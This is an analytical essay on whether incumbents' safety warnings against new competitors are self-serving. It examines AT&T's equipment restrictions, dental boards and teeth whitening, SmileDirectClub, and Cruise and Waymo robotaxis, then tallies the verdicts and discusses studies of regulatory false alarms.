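### The Carterfone

In 1957 the FCC told AT&T to allow any device that did no harm. AT&T rewrote its rule, but still banned devices that linked its network to another communications system. This ruled out the Carterfone, which the Texas inventor Thomas Carter began selling in 1959. The Carterfone let someone with a two-way radio talk to someone on a telephone. An operator at the radio's base station put a telephone handset on the Carterfone's cradle, and the device relayed the conversation without any electrical connection to the telephone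 line.

Carter's company made about 4,500 Carterfones by the end of 1966, and an FCC examiner found only one trivial incident. AT&T also argued more broadly that it couldn't be responsible for the network without controlling every part of it, and that other manufacturers would resist improvements that made their products obsolete.

In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service*, Commissioner Johnson (1968) answered for the FCC that telephone companies could set reasonable technical standards and revise them as the network improved. Owners of other equipment would have to meet the new standards or stop using it. AT&T's ban had been unlawful from the start because it covered harmless devices as well as harmful ones. Whether AT&T had known that the Carterfone was harmless did not matter, because AT&T would have banned it either way.

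### AT&T's protective device

After this ruling AT&T could have proposed technical standards, but it instead required customers to connect other companies' equipment through a protective device that AT&T supplied and the customer paid for. The FCC's *American Telephone and Telegraph Co. (A.T.&T.) "Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968) let this requirement take effect in January 1969 but expressly withheld approval. Johnson dissented, comparing AT&T to an electricity company that insisted on a monopoly over toasters.

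The device cost about $6 a month, while renting a home telephone from AT&T cost about $1.25, so connecting even a free telephone cost more than renting one. For the larger systems that offices used, the manufacturer Litton estimated that the device raised its customers' costs by 8% to 35%.

Litton gave up selling office telephone systems in 1974 and sued AT&T. The appeals judge Oakes (1983), in *Litton Systems Inc v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company*, describes what AT&T's own staff had written about the device:

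- **Early 1968.** AT&T asked a task force to make the strongest possible case against customers owning their telephones. The task force called such a device a "redundant, artificial and economic barrier" and recommended technical standards instead. AT&T proposed the device months later.
- **About 1971.** An internal report said that telephone companies found it "virtually impossible to cite cases of harm", although some customers had been connecting their own equipment for a long time.
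- **1972.** A senior manager wrote that unauthorised equipment had spread, but AT&T had "not been able to produce evidence of harm to anyone". His report recommended dropping the requirement.

These admissions deserve more weight than AT&T's public warnings because the people who wrote them had no reason to help its competitors. Two hotels in Atlanta provided further evidence. They used the same brand of switchboard, so any danger from it would have been the same in both. Yet the hotel that bought its switchboard directly from the manufacturer needed the protective device, while the one that leased from AT&T did not.

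AT&T's chairman, John deButts, nevertheless told state regulators in 1973 that letting customers connect approved equipment directly risked a "perhaps irreversible threat" to the network's performance. The company then gave the FCC figures showing that private lines with customers' own equipment produced at least 50% more trouble reports than those with only AT&T's equipment. On ordinary lines, the difference was more than 25%. The reports didn't establish the cause of the trouble. Customers who bought their own equipment may have used their lines more heavily or noticed faults that others missed.

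AT&T's best figure came from a survey of customers who used their own equipment to send data. In that survey, 8.5% were transmitting above the permitted power, which can interfere with other people's calls. This was a reason to check equipment against the limits, as supporters of technical standards wanted.

The jury found that AT&T had acted in bad faith, both in imposing the device and in opposing standards. It set damages at about $92 million, which the law tripled, and Oakes upheld the award. He had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Litton, so his account is not neutral. Litton had also acted dishonestly: some of its managers had paid bribes to win contracts, and its lawyers had concealed evidence. Several state regulators had supported AT&T's device. But AT&T never proved, to the FCC or at trial, that a competitor's equipment had caused any harm.

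### The electrical dangers

Some of the dangers were still possible, even if nobody had found a case. The FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, to study them. The Academy's panel included an AT&T executive, a vice president of AT&T's research laboratory and engineers from companies such as Xerox. Its report, *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970), concluded that connecting equipment to the network without any controls would be harmful.

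A chapter of the study, the National Academy of Sciences' *Transmission and Protection Considerations*, explains why. The main dangers were these:

| Danger | How a customer's equipment could cause it | Who would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| High voltage | A fault lets mains electricity on to the telephone line | Telephone workers |
| Excess signal power | A computer user transmits at high power to reduce errors | Other callers, who hear noise or other conversations |
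| An unbalanced line | A fault connects one of the line's two wires to the ground | Callers on neighbouring lines in the same cable |
| False control signals | Equipment sends a tone that the network uses to manage calls | Callers who are cut off or billed wrongly |

The high voltage could kill telephone workers, who often had to handle wires with bare hands because gloves were too clumsy for the work. The protective equipment already on the lines usually wouldn't react to 110 volts.

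The other dangers fell mostly on strangers, so customers couldn't be relied on to prevent them. Someone sending data gained by turning up the power, but doing so harmed other callers. Someone with an unbalanced line might not notice anything wrong. With the Hush-A-Phone, by contrast, only the user and the person on the other end heard the result.

But the panel also found that engineers could specify the limits clearly enough for anyone with ordinary technical training to follow. Dangerous voltage was perhaps the easiest problem to deal with, because it entered the network at a known point, where the customer's equipment met the line. The panel said that either AT&T's device or a properly enforced certification programme could protect the network.

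AT&T later cited the study as support for its device. In the letter accompanying the study, however, the National Academy of Sciences board said the choice between the two also depended on economic and social questions outside its scope. The study therefore supported AT&T's claim that some controls were necessary but gave no technical reason why AT&T had to supply them.

### A standard open to every manufacturer

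The FCC chose certification in 1975. Under its Part 68 rules, a manufacturer could register a model of telephone or other equipment by showing that it met published limits, including those on voltage, signal power and line balance. Customers could then plug it in without AT&T's device. The FCC extended the rules to office systems in 1976, at first only if they had built-in protective circuits, and dropped that condition in 1978.

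Telephone companies and state regulators challenged the programme in court, but the Fourth Circuit upheld it in *North Carolina Utilities Commission v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977). The telephone companies complained about the cost of registration, which their own equipment also required, though most of the equipment they already used was exempt. Manufacturers who didn't want to register could still connect their products through AT&T's device.

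One judge dissented, partly because telephone companies said they used profits from office equipment to keep home service cheap. If competitors took those profits, households might pay more. This was a serious argument for protecting AT&T's income, but it did not address the risk of electric shocks or crossed lines.

Part 68 also imposed burdens. Its procedures ran to 112 pages, according to the online History of Computer Communications. But a company could meet the requirements by building suitable equipment, whereas under the old system its customers had to pay AT&T no matter how safe its equipment was. As with the classification of submersibles, the check applied to the product, regardless of who made it.

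The evidence about harm after 1975 is indirect. Americans connected millions of telephones, answering machines and modems that AT&T hadn't supplied, and the FCC kept loosening its control. In 2000 it handed the job of writing standards and approving equipment to private bodies. *2000 biennial regulatory review of adopting technical criteria and approving terminal equipment* concludes that this change would not measurably increase the chance of harm to the network. The FCC would be unlikely to have reached that conclusion if registered equipment had been causing serious trouble.

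This record counts against deButts's prediction that certification would endanger the network, though it doesn't prove that unregulated equipment would have been safe, since the new equipment had to meet the limits. The published standard dealt with the electrical dangers and removed the barrier to competitors. The accusation against AT&T therefore holds up. The Hush-A-Phone and the Carterfone were harmless, and for other equipment AT&T insisted on an expensive device after its own task force had recommended a better solution.

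### Teeth whitening in North Carolina

Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s. By about 2003, salons and mall kiosks were offering the service for less. They typically gave customers a tray or strip coated with peroxide gel to put in their own mouths, often under a lamp. Peroxide is also the active ingredient in supermarket whitening strips.

The state's Board of Dental Examiners licenses dentists and acts against people who practise without a licence. Six of its eight members had to be practising dentists, and the state's other dentists elected them. Eight of the ten people who served on the board during the dispute also earned fees from whitening teeth, so the board was in effect a group of competitors as well as the regulator.

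Dentists complained to the board about the newcomers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, later examined these complaints. Few of them included a warning that customers might get hurt, and most were mainly about the newcomers' low prices.

From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop. Many warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. The board also wrote to shopping malls, suggesting that they consider evicting the kiosks, and persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn its licence holders. Non-dentists stopped offering the service in North Carolina.

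### The evidence on whitening injuries

The board gave several safety reasons. Peroxide can irritate the gums and make teeth sensitive. A dark tooth may be a sign of disease, which a kiosk worker might not recognise and whitening could hide. Some premises might be dirty, and staff might not be able to treat a customer's allergic reaction.

In 2011 the FTC rejected this defence, citing "a wealth of evidence" that whitening by non-dentists was a safe cosmetic procedure. Irritation and sensitivity usually pass, and they can also happen when a dentist does the whitening.

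Nobody systematically counted injuries at whitening kiosks, so the small number of reports doesn't prove there were few injuries. But dentists would have seen many of the customers with lasting damage, and they complained mostly about prices.

The European Union has taken a stricter view of the danger and since 2012 has banned whitening products that contain or release more than 6% hydrogen peroxide. For products between 0.1% and 6%, a dentist must carry out or supervise the first use. That requirement gives dentists business, but the 6% limit applies to them too and directly reduces the risk of burns. North Carolina's board could have asked the legislature for a similar limit, or for hygiene rules that any kiosk could follow. Instead, the board sent letters telling non-dentists to stop, regardless of how weak their gel was or how clean their premises were.

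A Connecticut rule was even harder to explain by safety. In 2011 the state's dental commission decided that only a dentist could shine a whitening lamp into a customer's mouth, but untrained customers could still position the lamp themselves, which made little sense if it was dangerous. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2015 because the lamp might cause some harm and the state needed only a conceivable reason for the rule, which is a very low standard of evidence.

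### What the Supreme Court decided

The North Carolina board's strongest defence was that it was simply enforcing state law, which defined dentistry to include removing stains from teeth. But the law didn't mention whitening, and it was unclear whether bleaching a tooth counted as removing a stain. The board could have asked a state court to stop a kiosk, which would have required a judge to settle the question, but it avoided this by sending letters instead.

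The board also argued that, as a state agency, it was immune from federal antitrust law, which forbids competitors from joining to shut out rivals. States may restrict competition, and their agencies often share this immunity.

In February 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that a board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates has immunity only if the state actively supervises its decisions. North Carolina had not supervised the letters. In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito argued that the board was a state agency because the legislature had created it and given it public duties, and that this should have been enough for immunity. He also warned that states would struggle to tell when professionals controlled a board.

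The Court decided only whether the board was immune, though its ruling is sometimes treated as proof that kiosk whitening is safe. A board without immunity could still be right about a danger. The evidence on safety comes from the FTC's decision, which an appeals court upheld in 2013. That evidence, the complaints about prices and the blanket order to stop together justify the accusation against the dentists.

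### SmileDirectClub

SmileDirectClub, founded in 2014, made a similar accusation against orthodontists, the specialists who straighten teeth. It sold clear plastic aligners by post for about $1,900, while orthodontists often charged $5,000 or more. Customers took a mould of their teeth at home or had them scanned in a shop, and a dentist or orthodontist approved the treatment remotely.

The American Association of Orthodontists complained to regulators in 36 states. Orthodontists warned that moving teeth without an in-person examination and X-rays could worsen undetected gum disease or bone loss and, in the worst cases, cause patients to lose teeth. The company replied that orthodontists were trying to protect their profits, which were certainly at risk.

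The Supreme Court's 2015 decision allowed SmileDirectClub to use antitrust law against dental boards, and it sued over the conduct of boards in Alabama, Georgia and California. The Alabama and Georgia boards wanted a dentist on the premises when an assistant scanned a customer's mouth. This requirement did little about the danger orthodontists described, because a scan only records the shape of the teeth and the dentist could be in the building without ever examining the customer.

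The FTC brought its own case against the Alabama board in 2021, and the board agreed to drop its requirement. Federal judges also let antitrust claims in Georgia and California go ahead. These outcomes support the company's complaint that some boards were obstructing a competitor, but they did not establish that treating people remotely was safe.

Customers complained of pain, loose teeth and bites that no longer fitted together. Complaints alone can't show how common such injuries were. The company had about 2 million customers, and some would have had problems with any treatment. A fair comparison would need the rate of such problems among similar patients whom orthodontists treated in person.

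SmileDirectClub also made the complaints harder to count. It required some customers who wanted refunds to sign agreements not to speak about their experience. The attorney general of Washington, DC, sued over this in 2022. In a June 2023 settlement, the company agreed to release more than 17,000 customers from the agreements and pay $500,000.

Those customers made up slightly less than 1% of the total, but this isn't an injury rate. Some may have wanted refunds for other reasons, and some injured customers may never have signed. Because the agreements gave customers refunds in exchange for their silence, the lack of public evidence of harm is less reassuring, and the company can't fairly cite it as a sign of safety.

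SmileDirectClub filed for bankruptcy in September 2023 with almost $900 million of debt, and closed that December after failing to find a rescuer. Customers in the middle of treatment lost the company's support, and those on payment plans were told to keep paying. The collapse is weak evidence about the safety of its aligners, since firms with safe products also go bankrupt. But it did show that when a company treating patients by post fails, those still in treatment may have no local dentist who knows their case.

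Better evidence for the orthodontists' warning came from Byte, a competitor of SmileDirectClub that also sold aligners by post. In October 2024 Byte's owner, Dentsply Sirona, stopped selling them after finding that Byte's screening might let through patients who shouldn't have the treatment. Dentsply Sirona lost sales by admitting this. The admission doesn't show how well SmileDirectClub screened its customers, but it does show that the weakness orthodontists had described could occur in practice.

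SmileDirectClub's accusation was partly right. Requiring a dentist to be nearby during a scan mainly protected dentists, but the warning about inadequate examinations was plausible and has since gained some support.

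## Robotaxis, drivers' unions and crash data

Robotaxis are taxis with no human driver. Cruise, then owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, brought them to San Francisco. People who could lose their jobs to the cars warned that the cars were dangerous, and so did the city's firefighters, whose jobs were not at risk.

### What drivers stand to lose

*War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026) quotes Bhairavi Desai, head of New York's Taxi Workers Alliance, calling robotaxis "an actual existential threat to the idea of this job at all". *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a union of Uber and Lyft drivers in Atlanta says Waymo is already lowering their pay. These drivers, who entered the market as competitors to taxis, are now incumbents. Uber itself is less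 threatened because it offers Waymo rides through its app in Atlanta and Austin.

Unions most want a rule requiring a human operator in every autonomous vehicle. The Teamsters, who represent truck and delivery drivers, backed two California bills to require this in heavy trucks. The legislature passed one in 2023 and the other in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. In 2025, Boston councillors proposed a similar rule that would cover robotaxis.

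A proposed ordinance in Minneapolis would have required companies to pay "safety monitors" at least a minimum wage to sit in the cars (Rogelberg, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Council members cited the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers as well as safety (MPR News, *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions*, 2026).

### The fire department's complaints

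By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department, which had no stake in the taxi trade, had recorded 55 incidents that year in which robotaxis got in its way, for example by blocking fire engines or driving into emergency scenes. The city's transport officials also objected to letting the companies expand, but their agency had some stake in the trade because it had sold taxi medallions for $250,000 each.

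State regulators nevertheless voted 3–1 that month to let Cruise and Waymo sell rides across the city at all hours. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine that was responding to an emergency, and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

Cruise answered its critics mainly with crash statistics. It ran full-page newspaper advertisements headed "Humans are terrible drivers", and reported 65% fewer collisions than human ridesharing drivers over its first million driverless miles. The statistics didn't address the firefighters' concerns, because a car can block a fire engine without hitting anything.

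### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as an impact on the car's side, so the car started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

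Cruise staff met regulators the next day. They knew about the dragging but didn't mention it. The DMV said Cruise showed it footage only up to the car's first stop, while Cruise said it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play all of it, but that a bad internet connection had probably kept some regulators from seeing it properly. The firm found no plan to deceive the regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators.

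The consequences came over the next 14 months:

- **October 2023.** The DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver, and the company soon stopped driverless service across the country.
- **June 2024.** California's Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500.
- **September 2024.** Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, for incomplete crash reports.
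- **November 2024.** Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay $500,000.
- **December 2024.** General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

The penalties came to about $2.1 million, which was trivial beside that investment. Losing its permits and the trust of regulators harmed Cruise far more.

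Crash data suggest that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers, though one terrible crash doesn't establish this. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that an ordinary driver might have reported to the police. Cruise said it had driven roughly 5 million driverless miles, which gives about eight such crashes per million miles, compared with the study's rate of about four for human drivers. The comparison is rough, because Cruise drove mostly in dense parts of San Francisco and didn't publish the detailed mileage that a fair comparison needs.

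### Waymo's crash record

Waymo does publish its mileage, by city. In a peer-reviewed paper in 2025, Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026:

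| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row means that Waymo's cars were in about three such crashes, where average drivers would have been in about 58.

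Waymo stands to gain from these results, and it chose the benchmark. Because drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, Waymo adjusts the human injury rate upward. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo also weights the benchmark toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous.

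Teoh and colleagues at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) made neither adjustment. They compared crashes over about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with police-reported crashes in the surrounding urban areas. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes overall and 81% fewer with injuries. In San Francisco, their rate for human drivers was 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's own benchmark is 6.71. Even against the lower figure, Waymo had about 76% fewer injury crashes.

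The overall result depends heavily on which crashes count. Robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact, and Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported incidents in the study, or 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate of police-reported crashes. But the researchers read every description and judged that only 64 were serious enough that an ordinary driver might have reported them. That judgement is subjective but plausible, since Waymo estimates that in 41% of its collisions neither vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mph.

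Insurance claims avoid this problem because the people who suffered the damage decide whether to file them. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the advantage was almost as large against new cars with modern safety features.

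Some of Waymo's advantage in injuries comes from its cars driving empty. The Waymo car had nobody inside in 31 of the 64 crashes, so there were fewer people to hurt. This is a real benefit, but the extra traffic from empty cars could cancel it out.

The average driver is also an easy standard to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that cities should demand a higher standard. That is reasonable as a goal for road safety, but a city deciding whether to admit Waymo has to compare it with the drivers already on the road.

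Professional drivers would be a better comparison for a taxi service than all drivers, but Waymo says no public data allow an equally thorough comparison with them. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College in New York attempted one and reported that Waymo was less safe than the city's taxis and ridesharing cars. They retracted the report after Waymo pointed out serious errors. Nessen reports that their revised version found that Waymo had 62% fewer injury crashes and 87% fewer crashes with serious injury or death.

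The revised result went against the position of Sam Schwartz, who led the team. He is a former taxi driver and a prominent sceptic of self-driving cars, and had just published a novel about terrorists who hijack them. Waymo's driverless miles come from other cities, so the comparison can't show how its cars would perform in New York.

### Too few miles to measure deaths

Human drivers in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would be in about one every 50 million miles, so Waymo's record of none in the study proved little.

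At the rate human drivers have fatal crashes, Waymo's 271 million miles would be expected to result in about six deaths. In 2025 at least two people died in crashes in which another vehicle ran into a driverless Waymo. Even if those were the only deaths, a company as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time by chance. Waymo's much lower rate of serious injuries makes a higher death rate than human drivers' unlikely, but the company hasn't driven enough miles to establish how many lives its cars save.

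None of this automatically applies to other companies. *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports that Tesla launched its driverless Cybercab service in six cities in Texas and Florida in September 2026. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) notes that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo volunteers the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. The earlier argument about disclosure implies that a company with good figures should want to publish them.

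### School buses and blocked streets

A good average safety record can hide a specific fault. US drivers must stop for school buses that are letting children on or off, but Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past them. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026).

Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 and said it had already updated the software in every affected car. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that the agency said most of the incidents had happened after the update.

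Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, though schools were closed for part of that time. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. But a child crossing in front of a bus relies on every car stopping, so a low number of incidents can't show that the risk is small. The NTSB is investigating a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries.

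San Francisco's complaints also continued. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that Waymo cars malfunctioned during power cuts and added to traffic jams on 4 July 2026, and that the city took its concerns to Washington. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. Crash rates don't capture this danger. A dead traffic light that confuses one human driver usually doesn't stop the others, but it can stop hundreds of cars running the same software at once.

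### What a person in the car would prevent

A human operator would help with some of these dangers more than others:

| Danger | Would an operator help? | A narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Sometimes, if the operator is paying attention | Compulsory crash and mileage data, with suspension for a bad record |
| Blocking emergency crews | Yes, by moving the car | A duty to clear an area on request, and controls that firefighters can use |
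| Passing school buses | Yes, by braking in time | Fines, and no driving near schools at bus times until tests confirm a fix |

An operator might also have kept the Cruise car from moving again with a woman underneath it. But people find it hard to stay alert when a machine does nearly all the driving. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat had been looking at her phone.

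Operators could also do little about many of Waymo's remaining crashes. Almost half of its injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and in the IIHS study the other driver usually ran into the Waymo.

The rule would also remove most of the saving from driverless cars, so companies might withdraw. If average drivers then made the same trips, there would be about three more injury crashes per million miles, based on the rates in Waymo's table. The increase would be smaller if taxi drivers are safer than average or if some passengers took the bus.

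California has tried narrower rules that address the firefighters' complaint without stopping the service. Since July 2026, its police have been able to issue notices for driverless cars' traffic violations, and companies must direct their cars away from an emergency within two minutes of a request.

Other places have reached different decisions:

- **Minneapolis.** The mayor vetoed the ordinance requiring a person in the car, and on 15 October 2026 the council failed to override the veto, according to FOX 9's *Driverless rideshares* (2026).
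- **New York.** Autonomous cars still need a driver behind the wheel. Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow robotaxis outside New York City, as IT之家's *纽约叫停自动驾驶出租车扩张计划，Waymo 表示失望* (2026) reports. Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*, attributes the company's failure in the city to the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions.
- **Illinois.** A bill for a pilot programme had stalled by November 2026 while drivers warned of job losses, according to Shepherd (2026), in *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls*.
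- **Massachusetts.** Boston's proposal did not end the dispute there. In October 2026 drivers' unions rallied in neighbouring Cambridge and testified about economic and safety risks, as Petersen (2026), in *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo*, reports.

Uber and Waymo also lobby, and spent more than $15 million lobbying New York state officials in the first half of 2026 (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying*). Most of that, $12.7 million, came from an Uber-backed group campaigning on car insurance.

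### Different verdicts for Cruise and Waymo

Cruise's record refutes the accusation that safety warnings about its cars were incumbents protecting their market. The cars obstructed firefighters, one dragged a pedestrian, and the company withheld information that regulators needed to judge the danger.

The accusation that drivers' unions raise safety concerns to protect their market mostly holds for warnings about Waymo crashes. Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, and requiring a human operator would protect drivers' jobs more reliably than it would prevent the remaining injuries. The accusation is wrong about school buses and blocked emergency crews, because those dangers are real and an operator would reduce them, although narrower rules could do so at much lower cost.

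The unions had the same motive to oppose both companies and asked for the same rule, so their opposition didn't show which company was safer. The companies differed in their cars and in what they let outsiders check. Waymo published its mileage, which let IIHS test its claims. Cruise asked the public to trust its statistics and then left the dragging out of its account of the crash.

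## How often the accusation was right

The accusation has now come up in ten disputes, counting Cruise and Waymo separately:

| Dispute | Who warned, and what they stood to gain | Was the danger real? | Did the rule they wanted fit it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan | Submersible builders and operators: less competition | Yes | Yes: classification | Refuted |
| Theranos | Scientists and employees: nothing. Rival laboratories would have kept customers | Yes | Yes: published comparisons | Refuted |
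| Drones near crop dusters | Spraying pilots: their work | Yes, though collisions are rare so far | Mostly: drones that detect aircraft and give way | Refuted |
| Cruise | Drivers' unions: jobs. Firefighters: nothing | Yes | Partly: a human operator | Refuted |
| Uber and Lyft | Taxi owners: the value of their medallions | Insurance gap and assaults, yes; more road deaths, probably not | Partly: insurance, but not minimum fares | Mixed |
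| DJI | American drone makers: sales | Weak security, yes; spying, unproven | Partly: limits on federal purchases, but not a ban on all new foreign models | Mixed |
| SmileDirectClub | Orthodontists: patients | Plausible, with some later support | No: a dentist nearby during a scan | Mixed |
| Waymo | Drivers' unions: jobs | School buses and blocked emergency crews, yes; more crashes, no | Partly: a human operator | Mixed |
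| AT&T | The telephone monopoly: equipment sales | Not from the Hush-A-Phone or Carterfone; possible from other equipment | No: a device only AT&T supplied | Upheld |
| Teeth whitening | Dentists: whitening fees | Minor | No: orders to all non-dentists to stop | Upheld |

The verdicts come to four refuted, four mixed and two upheld. The three claims inside the accusation did not do equally well:

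| Claim | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents stood to gain | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The danger was absent or minor | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| The rule did little except protect incumbents | 3 | 4 | 3 |

In eight disputes, at least one warning was true or plausible. In seven, incumbents or their allies wanted at least one rule that would have served them better than it served the public. Often both were true of the same dispute, as when taxi owners were right about insurance but also wanted a minimum fare.

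These totals depend on how one divides the disputes. Counting the four warnings about ridesharing separately, or treating Cruise and Waymo as one dispute, would change them.

### Why ten disputes give no general rate

The accusation was right in two of these ten disputes, but that is not a reliable estimate of how often it is right in general. The disputes are far from a random sample, and even if they were one, two out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

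Five people died in Titan, and three official bodies wrote long reports about it. When a false warning keeps a harmless product off the market, nobody dies and nobody holds an inquiry. The Hush-A-Phone is an exception because its maker fought the telephone companies for eight years, when most small firms would have given up.

Suppose incumbents warn about 1,000 products, of which 100 are dangerous. Half of the dangerous ones end in a well-known disaster or scandal, while only 2% of the 900 safe ones end in a well-known court case. People will remember 50 true warnings and 18 false ones. They will think incumbents are right about three times in four, although only one warning in ten was true.

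Some true warnings disappear from the record as well. If Stockton Rush had taken the industry's advice in 2018, there would have been no disaster to prove his critics right, and some people might still think their warnings were unfounded. An entrant that quietly fixes a fault has no reason to accuse anyone. Counting these cases would push the rate the other way, but nobody knows how many there are.

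### The 88 alleged false alarms

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner examined a larger sample of 88 health and environmental scares that other writers had described as false alarms. For the agency's first report on the subject, in 2001, the editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of false alarms, but none proved suitable.

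Hansen and Tickner applied two criteria. Regulators had to have acted on the suspected risk, and later evidence had to give at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. Only four cases met both. Their list of cases breaks down like this:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
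| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Other risks ignored | 7 | Nuclear power |
| One risk traded for another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in the United States, 1976 |

The other three false alarms led to the American warning label on saccharin, the long reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a blight returned.

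Four out of 88 is less than 5%, but this figure understates how often warnings are false. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, yet Hansen and Tickner didn't count that false alarm among the four because no government restricted the vaccine. Their criterion makes sense for judging regulators, but it leaves out false warnings that governments didn't act on.

False alarms make up 4 of 32 cases, or one in eight, if only the genuine false alarms and the real risks are counted. If all 11 unregulated alarms were also false, the share would be 15 of 43, about a third. If all 32 unsettled cases were false as well, it would be 47 of 75, or 63%. The answer therefore depends mostly on cases that scientists had not settled.

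Critics think the classification hid false alarms. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) was an earlier version of the study. Cox (2007) replied in the same journal with *Regulatory False Positives*, objecting that Hansen and colleagues had labelled risks "real" without evidence of actual or potential harm. For example, they treated an assumption that children swallowed contaminated soil as evidence that the risk from dioxin was real. They also treated some statistical associations as proof of cause, and cautious upper limits as true values.

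The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of environmental campaigners, complained in a commentary published by Cambridge Network that genetically modified crops and mobile phones did not belong among the unsettled cases. It also mistakenly listed the MMR vaccine among them.

Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently. Cox's objection is serious because it concerns the 28 "real" risks, which make the four false alarms look few. But many of those 28, such as PCBs, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, would count as real without any doubtful criteria. Most of the 88 cases also came from a few writers who believed that regulators overreact and presumably picked examples they thought were strong. The large number of real dangers among those examples weakens their argument.

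The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can be expensive and that questioning motives does little to identify one. After an outbreak among soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole US population. Two congressmen hinted that the programme was a "rip-off" that would enrich vaccine manufacturers. They were right to doubt it, but British researchers had a better reason. The researchers had injected six volunteers with the virus, and four developed minor symptoms. They concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely.

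About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme. One in 100,000 to 200,000 of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal nerve disease, compared with fewer than one in a million other people. The epidemic never came, but Hansen and Tickner think the decision to vaccinate was defensible at the time, because much of what scientists knew suggested that swine flu could return, and it could have killed millions.

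### What licensing does for customers

Few of those 88 warnings came from competitors. Occupational licensing, which requires people to have legal permission to do a job, is a closer test of incumbents' claims. Professional associations often lobby for licensing on the grounds that unqualified people would harm the public, and researchers can check whether customers fare better where the rules are stricter.

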